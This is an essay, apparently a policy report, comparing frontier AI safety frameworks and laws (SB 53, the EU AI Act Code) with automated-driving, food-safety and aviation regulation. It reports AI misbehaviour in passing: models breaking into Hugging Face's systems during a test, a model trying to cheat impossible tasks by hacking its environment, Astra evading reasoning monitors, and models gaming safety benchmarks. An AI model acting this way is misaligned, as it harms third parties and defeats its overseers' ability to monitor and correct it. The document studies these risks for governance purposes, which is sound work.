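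On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

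In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds would be

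1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why refusals alone could not justify the release. OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and restrictions on suspicious accounts, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The other danger is that the model attacks something without being told to. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Astra's predecessor, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, which matters because 100 tests without an attempt would rule out only a rate above about 3%, by the same formula as for robotaxi deaths.

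OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it has more control over the reasoning it writes down. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI considers this acceptable for now because Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. But that record comes partly from tests, and the monitors are supposed to catch what the tests miss.

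The evidence that OpenAI followed its own rule is mixed. It held back its largest training run until 28 August and delayed parts of the release, which must have been expensive. But some development continued after 7 August, and the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified an adequate standard. By the time it formally rated Astra Critical, it had already decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still planning the revision on 18 August, and two weeks later it rated Astra using the 2025 threshold.

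The announcements include neither the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation nor the standard that OpenAI applied. An outside examiner would want both, including any reservations in the recommendation and the date the standard was settled.

### Why cars are easier to assess

A robotaxi company can exclude snow from its operational design domain (ODD) and keep its cars in the depot when snow is likely. A general-purpose model has no fixed ODD, because its users decide what to do with it. The nearest equivalent is a limit on who can use the model and with which tools, such as OpenAI's restricted access to Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI also requires a new assessment when a change in deployment makes the old one out of date, such as letting users retrain a model or publishing its weights. These limits are harder to define than a speed or an amount of rain, because a security engineer and a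 criminal may both ask the model to find a flaw in the same browser.

Rain also doesn't adapt to the car. Attackers do, so a safeguard that worked in testing may fail after someone publishes a new trick.

Frontier models have no accepted accident rate either. Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers because people crash often enough to measure a rate. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in 100 years would take about 300 years without one. Developers therefore measure a model's abilities and how much it adds to what people could do before. For weapons, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's is the best AI models of 2023. This approach is sensible, but it measures how much a model would help a possible attacker, so someone still has to judge how much harm would follow.

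Competitors can also affect the standard. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, whereas a vehicle authority would not let a carmaker fit worse brakes because a competitor had done so. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and conclude that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

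A carmaker can keep dangerous tests on a closed track, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before any release. Checking a frontier model only when it is ready for sale would therefore be too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, accordingly covers research and internal use as well as release.

The evidence report is the part of a frontier framework that most resembles the safety case in the UN driving rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims in its section on misaligned models, some with subclaims, and then lists limitations. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and one limitation is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. An examiner can challenge such an argument claim by claim, but no authority has to accept it before Anthropic releases a model.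 However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and similar documents now respond to legal duties in California and the European Union.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the start of a week of digital meetings that also included the AI for Good summit. Baidu and Waymo had spoken at the previous year's summit. Governments, international organisations, companies, academics and civil-society groups took part in the Dialogue. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

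At the second day's session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, the co-chair from Costa Rica, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argued that the world doesn't need more principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented". Her remarks are taken from the UN's automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*, which is not an official record. She pointed out that institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of 2025's 107 notable AI models. She argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks people measure and which tests they accept. The frontier frameworks support her point, since the developers choose the thresholds and mostly run the tests themselves.

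Rebecca Finlay, the other co-chair, leads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other groups. She said 170 countries attended. She also called for private developers to disclose more, and for standards and outside evaluation to make sense of what they disclose.

The company speaker on the opening panel was Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology-services firm that is not among METR's twelve frontier developers. He described the burden of complying with different rules around the world. Infosys had tried to build an AI model to match the requirements of one set of rules with those of another, and found it much harder than expected. For example, "transparency" in an ISO standard means a company can explain its model, while in the EU's AI Act it means the company can provide enough evidence, such as system logs. Ahmed's solution was to compare the individual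 controls behind each term.

This was a useful contribution, but it was not a safety framework. Nobody presented or formally submitted one in the opening speeches or in the panel's first answers. A developer that gave the UN its framework at such a meeting would gain publicity but no approval. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the Dialogue as a place for countries to learn from one another, not a "top-down platform". He presented the UN's ideas for connecting national rules as guideposts rather than recommendations. One idea was to link different countries' supervised test environments so that regulators could share evidence. The Dialogue could agree on what to discuss next, but unlike WP.29 it could not vote on rules, and it had no power to stop a release or demand a company's test results.

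Costa Rica proposed a modest programme for the period before the 2027 Dialogue: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports, and tests in more languages. Mutual recognition of tests and audits would come later. This is the right order because OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for automated research are so far apart.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the Dialogue, presented its first report on the opening day. According to IISD, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI and its capabilities. Gill added that the panel had stressed a shift from overseeing a fixed model to governing systems that use tools, act over many steps and change over time. Astra's release two months later partly supports the warning. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards considerably, but only after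 its models had broken into another company, and Astra was better than its predecessor at evading one of the most important safeguards.

In September the UN Security Council discussed AI at a meeting in New York. Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can make decisions that bind states, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them.

### Making voluntary disclosures comparable

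Japan's representative on the panel, Yoichi Iida, put forward the existing Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, launched a reporting framework that asks all such organisations about their practices under the code.

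The OECD describes its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* as the first international tool of its kind. Its analysis of submissions from 20 organisations in various sectors and countries covers how they identify and manage risks, what they publish, how they govern themselves, how they mark AI-generated content, what safety research they do and how they advance global interests. In March 2026 the OECD was testing a simpler second version of the framework.

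When companies answer a common set of questions, readers don't have to search through documents with different structures, and they can more easily see when a company has avoided a subject. Common questions can also help connect national approaches. Iida reported that Japan was comparing the Hiroshima framework with one from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, and had found far more similarities than gaps.

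The answers are still self-reported. The OECD's description doesn't provide for an inspector to repeat tests or examine internal records, and organisations can decline to reply. Organisations can also give the same answer while applying different standards. Anthropic and OpenAI could both truthfully answer that they have a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, though one company's threshold is a doubling of the pace and the other's is a fivefold increase. The form would be more useful to regulators if it included the threshold itself, the latest test result and the name of an outside body that had checked it.

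## Laws that turn frontier AI frameworks into duties: California and the European Union

Frontier AI frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and under a voluntary code they can use a framework to show that they comply. Neither law sets the capability level at which a model needs stronger protection, so developers still choose their own thresholds.

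### Publishing a rule, following it and meeting a standard

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a developer commits in its framework not to release any model that breaks into a protected test network in more than 10% of attempts, unless outside experts have tested the model's safeguards. The developer then releases a model that succeeds in 15% of attempts, and no outside experts have tested its safeguards.

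If the law contains only a duty to publish, the release is legal as long as the framework is on the company's website. Critics can point out the broken promise, but no authority can act on it. Under a duty to follow the framework, the release is illegal, though the developer could have made it legal by raising its limit to 20% beforehand. Under a duty to reach a set level of safety, such as a 5% limit written into the law, the developer would have to meet that limit whatever its framework contained.

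A legal duty to follow its own framework also gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace "10% of attempts" with "appropriate testing", which is much harder to breach. Setting the level in law avoids this, but lawmakers then have to choose the test and the number, and both can go out of date quickly. For example, the public hacking test on which OpenAI's Astra got full marks would no longer be of much use. The UN driving rules are a compromise, since the manufacturer proposes most of the criteria but an authority can reject the manufacturer's evidence before the first sale.

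### Whom SB 53 covers and what they must publish

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. The official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the resulting bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

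California's SB 53 builds on company practice. The legislature found that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts toward the total, so the law covers a company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, which add up to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have to publish a framework. Smaller ones must publish a basic report on each new model and report incidents.

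The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. According to the committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore apparently satisfy the item on outside assessment by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors.

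The law also requires the company to "implement" and "comply with" its framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This wording appears to let a company change a rule and explain the change up to a month later, perhaps after releasing a model that would have broken the old rule.

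With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of any outside evaluation. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This prohibition may be one of the law's more useful provisions, because it covers claims a company makes outside its framework.

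### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. It covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control over a model, but only when these injure or kill someone. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The only category that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during tests designed to provoke it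 doesn't count.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may not be reportable under this law. Nobody is known to have been injured, so unless the damage was enormous, the break-in would qualify only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. In response to opposition, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That reduces paperwork, but the state may not hear about the near misses from which it could learn most.

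Large developers must separately send the office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. SB 53 does not protect contractors or staff in other jobs, but an older California law protects employees who report legal violations. Since a developer that breaks its framework now violates the law, an employed engineer not covered by SB 53 can probably report this safely, but would be more exposed when reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

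The signed text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version, and allows only the state's attorney general to sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion. A penalty that small is unlikely to decide whether the larger company delays a valuable model. Bad publicity or a lawsuit that forces it to hand over internal documents may well worry it more.

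Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. The state can therefore enforce the duty but has no routine way to check whether companies comply. It has to rely on whistleblowers, incident reports and what the companies publish.

### SB 53 in late 2026

SB 53's section on frameworks has been in California's legal code since 1 January 2026, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or the courts could override SB 53, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

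In late October 2026, federal bills to override state AI laws were still drafts. One came from Anthropic, which had supported SB 53. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the leaked draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to critics that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

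Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is roughly as strict as California's rules, or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead, and breaking it counts as breaking SB 53.

In August, the White House announced that it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House refused to reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework would qualify.

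There is little public evidence yet on how well the California law works. The first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027, along with advice on whether the law still covers the right companies and models.

### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including with simulated attacks. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

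These duties apply to the risk itself, so the EU goes further than requiring a company to follow its own document. But like the UN rule that a car must be free from unreasonable risk, the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. According to the European Commission, one of its three chapters, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few providers whose models have systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

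Signing the Code is voluntary. In a statement that accompanies *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting describe the chapter as specifying "a way of complying". A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing does not by itself prove compliance, since the company still has to do what the Code requires. A future European standard could give companies more certainty, because a provider that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the Act.

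The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to write two main documents. One of these, the "Safety and Security Framework", covers the company's general approach. It sets out levels of risk, the safeguards needed at each level, when the company expects to reach the next one, and who is responsible. The company must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

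The "Model Report" covers one model and contains the risk assessment, the test results and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should normally have it by the time the model goes on the market. Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

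In the EU, the regulator sees the full documents, while the public may get only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. In California, the public gets the framework and the state receives little beyond it. The EU's approach allows better technical scrutiny if the AI Office has enough specialists to read what it receives. California's approach lets journalists and rival researchers help with that scrutiny, but they have to work with redacted material.

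The Code is also stricter about reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The cybersecurity category covers cyberattacks even if no one is injured, so it fits an event like the Hugging Face break-in much better than SB 53's definition does.

### What the AI Office can enforce now

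The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the year in between as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems, but it did not propose changing these dates.

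The AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives companies another reason to sign it.

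A provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval before it releases a model. Unlike a carmaker, which needs type approval before it can sell a car, the provider can start selling while officials are still reading its Model Report.

### What happens to a capability threshold

Both laws keep the capability thresholds of company policies, and both leave the most important choice, the level, to the company.

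| | Company policy | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | The company chooses | Catastrophic risks as the law defines them | Four named risks, plus any others the company identifies |
| Form of the threshold | The company chooses | The company chooses, and may use several tiers | Normally measurable tiers based on capabilities, including one the model hasn't reached |
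| Level of the threshold | The company chooses | The company chooses | The company chooses, and must justify its choice to the AI Office |
| If a model crosses it | Whatever the policy provides | The company must do what its framework promises | The company may continue only if it finds the risk acceptable |

The four risks in the Code are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is neither in SB 53's definition nor among OpenAI's three tracked areas. Anthropic's thresholds leave out cyberattacks, so the company has to address them elsewhere to satisfy the Code.

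SB 53 also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than some company policies do. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model that caused $5 billion in damage would be catastrophic under the California law, but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI could keep that definition for its own purposes, but its California framework has to cover the smaller catastrophes too.

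Companies can solve this problem by writing a separate document for regulators. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for being the first to do this. Calvin says its "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its main policy and contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

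Calvin has identified a weakness in the duty to follow the framework. If the duty applies only to the document that a company publishes for SB 53, the company can make its ambitious promises in another document and change them freely. California could still act if the company made false claims about that other document, but a false claim is harder to prove than a breach of the duty. The attorney general could reduce the uncertainty by asking each company to list every document in its SB 53 framework.

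### What METR could check

A duty to follow a framework is of little use if nobody outside the company can tell whether it complied. The best recent evidence on whether outsiders can tell comes from METR, an AI evaluation group, which reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examines Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers had no information beyond the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

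Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. This is worrying because the main reason for the low risk will stop applying as the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples in the internal version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone reading only the public report would have missed this, which is a strong argument for giving regulators the unredacted text, as the EU's Code does.

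METR had much better access for its next review, which covered AI that speeds up AI research, including access to the private risk report and extensive other internal data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

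So a company and a well-informed examiner can look at much the same evidence and disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its previous risk report, so an auditor has to establish which version applied on which day. A law that only requires the company to have a threshold probably won't solve either problem. Someone also needs the authority to settle the disagreement, and in California that would be a court, perhaps years later.

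Better access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. That is much better than silent deletion, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the parts they can't see. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

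In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. She argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety benchmark only because its training taught it to game such tests. These are good reasons to doubt any certificate that a frontier model is "safe", but an auditor can still check simpler matters, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and reported all the results.

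### The auditors promised to the White House

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily promised to hire such auditors. In September 2026 they signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no dates, but the White House published some in December.

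By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

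The auditors are due a month before the standards, which is an odd order. An auditor that starts in December could help make the standards testable, but might then have to judge rules it helped write. The companies choose both the auditor and the internal standards, and the published deadlines include no duty to publish the findings.

Still, the accord should produce outside auditors three years before the 2030 date that California's legislators considered and then dropped. If it works, it will also show which records auditors need and how long an audit takes. A company could make its promise binding without a new law by writing into its California framework that an independent auditor will check its compliance every year and that it will publish the result. SB 53 would then require the company to follow that rule for as long as the rule stayed in the framework.

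## Can voluntary frameworks inform binding rules? The cases compared

The table compares the company documents with the evidence that manufacturers will need under UN Regulation No. 185.

| Author | System covered | Measurable threshold | Who checks | What is public | If it falls short | Use by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve and Warwick | Training and test data for driving systems | Scores, but no pass mark | No outside checker named | The method in outline | No consequence | GRVA heard a presentation |
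| Baidu | Robotaxis | None published | Baidu | Nine headings and some unsourced figures | No stated consequence | None known |
| Waymo | Robotaxis | Yes, but the limits are private | Waymo; outsiders can check its crash counts | Methods, twelve release criteria, crash data | Waymo delays or limits the release | None known, though much of it would fit a UN safety case |
| XPENG | Driver assistance | None published | Delegates took rides | A press release | No stated consequence | None known |
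| OICA | Data from validating simulations | Unknown | The UN drafting group | The paper's title and history | The group can reject it | Agreed content went into the driving rules |
| Manufacturers under Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving systems | Mostly the manufacturer's own | An independent reviewer, then the approval authority | Still under debate | No approval, or withdrawal | The evidence will decide approvals |
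| OpenAI and Anthropic | General-purpose AI | Capability thresholds, mostly in words | Mainly the companies, with some outside reviews | Policies and redacted reports | The company decides, within California and EU law | California enforces published frameworks; the EU accepts them as part of showing compliance |

Regulators have adopted the form of these documents much more than their numerical limits. The UN rules require a safety case and California requires a framework, but no regulator in the table is known to have copied a company's numerical limit. A company's failure to follow its own document has consequences outside the company only where a law or an approval imposes them. The clearest influence on a binding text came from OICA's paper, which dealt with a narrow technical point and arrived while the experts were still drafting the text.

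### Why start from company practice

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer use the title term for rules that require firms to write their own plans for reaching a public goal. Other rules prescribe equipment, such as seat belts, or a result, such as a maximum braking distance. Coglianese and Lazer argue that firm-written plans suit problems where firms differ a lot and regulators can't easily measure the result. Automated driving meets both conditions, since the systems vary widely and deaths are too rare for regulators to measure safety quickly.

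Firms also know their own systems best. An engineer who has worked on a camera for years knows how it fails in low sun, which an official would have to learn from documents. But as Coglianese and Lazer point out, the hazards that only the firm can spot are also the easiest for it to leave out of its plan, especially if they are expensive to fix. An authority therefore needs sources of information other than the firm's plan, such as whistleblowers, incident reports and its own tests.

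Technology also changes faster than fixed tests. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare fixed rules to guardrails on a road and argue that AI has too many uses for such rules to cover them all. They prefer a "leash", meaning rules that let the technology develop but keep people in charge of it. They still accept fixed tests for narrow tasks. For example, an emergency brake that uses AI can take the same test as any other brake. The weakness of the leash approach is that it relies on companies to supervise their own AI, and Coglianese and Crum warn that without audits firms may merely "go through the motions".

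Existing practice also shows what is feasible. Waymo publishes the report numbers behind its crash counts, so a competitor can't easily claim that doing so is impossible. But existing practice shows only what a company was willing to do at the time. A law that copied Anthropic's promises, for example, would fall short of what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Regulators should treat the best current practice as a minimum for large companies, and check whether smaller ones can afford it.

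### What happened when governments required safety plans

Food safety provides some of the best evidence. In the 1990s American regulators began to require a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A food processor lists what could go wrong at each stage, chooses the points where it can control the danger, and sets a limit for each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then keeps records and corrects any breach. The processor sets these limits itself, much as a manufacturer proposes most of the criteria under Regulation No. 185.

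Coglianese and Lazer report that Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after HACCP began, but they caution that the comparison doesn't account for other causes. Their figures for chemical accidents have the same problem. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first federal rule requiring safety plans dates from 1992, halfway through that period.

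*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) had a better basis for comparison because 14 US states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals and others did not. Coglianese and Crum cite it as evidence that such laws reduced toxic air pollution.

Compliance was much less impressive. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44. The hazard analysis was incomplete in 42 plants. The 47 plants were less than 1% of the total, and the rest may have done better if the department picked plants it already suspected.

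The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Staff in its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year. On about half of these visits, the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork. An approval authority that reads a safety case without testing the car would be in much the same position.

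Salmonella fell even though most of the reviewed plans had serious gaps, so an imperfect plan may well be better than none. But the most common gap was in the hazard analysis, and a firm can't control a hazard it hasn't identified.

### How companies can shape the test

A company can mislead a regulator without publishing a single false figure. Selective disclosure means publishing the favourable results and leaving out the rest. Suppose a driving system is exactly as safe as a human driver, and its developer compares the two on 20 independent measures. If each measure has a 5% chance of showing a significant advantage by luck, the chance of at least one such result is

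1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The developer can then focus its publicity on that measure. A regulator can prevent much of this by choosing the measures before anyone sees the results and requiring the developer to report every result. The regulator should still let developers propose other measures, because they may know of a danger that the official list misses.

Early documents can also limit which options officials consider later. After two years of discussing safety cases, officials may see a proposal for simple pass marks as a step backwards, even where pass marks would work. Someone has to write the first draft, and industry often does because it has the staff, but governments can change it. The United Kingdom got a longer list of AI risks into the UN group's document than OICA and CLEPA had proposed. GRVA also heard about Tsinghua's safety index at the same session as OASISS. Inviting competing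 methods is probably the best protection against an early document narrowing the debate.

A company can also weaken its policy after a regulator has come to rely on it. Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause, and OpenAI allows itself to reduce safeguards if a competitor does. A regulator can record the version it based its decision on, let the company strengthen it freely, and require consent before the company weakens it. Banning all changes would be a mistake, because the policies would soon be out of date and companies would promise less to begin with.

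### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

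Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

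The main danger of any safety case is that its author starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and then looks for evidence to support it. A robotaxi company with 100 million good miles could easily make this mistake, since a long clean record makes a rare fault seem less likely than it is. The UN rules require an independent reviewer, but the Nimrod team had an independent adviser too. Authorities should therefore ask what the reviewer challenged and what changed as a result, because a review that changed nothing could mean either that the safety case was excellent or that the reviewer didn't read it critically.

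Haddon-Cave (2017) later complained of a culture of "paper safety". The faults he listed included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing to industry, audits that checked only process, and too little input from the people who operate the equipment. His inquiry proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". A new name won't do much by itself, but an authority could also require the company to begin its Risk Case with the most plausible ways its system might kill someone. Remote operators and maintenance staff should contribute, because they see failures that the designers don't.

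The Nimrod is a single example, studied because it went badly wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave also found that a good safety case would have saved the aircraft, which supports doing them properly.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

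The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised some Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf. In 2020 the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that one of these employees had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about repeated activation of MCAS and faulty sensor data, but had not passed them on to the FAA. In a Boeing simulator, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, whereas federal guidelines assume four. Boeing did not share this result and had no duty to do so.

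The committee's staff blamed "regulatory capture", in which an authority comes to serve the industry it oversees. They cited several cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. Coglianese and Lazer warn that vague rules make capture easier, because a sympathetic inspector can interpret them in the firm's favour. The UN standard of a "competent and careful" driver leaves room for such interpretation.

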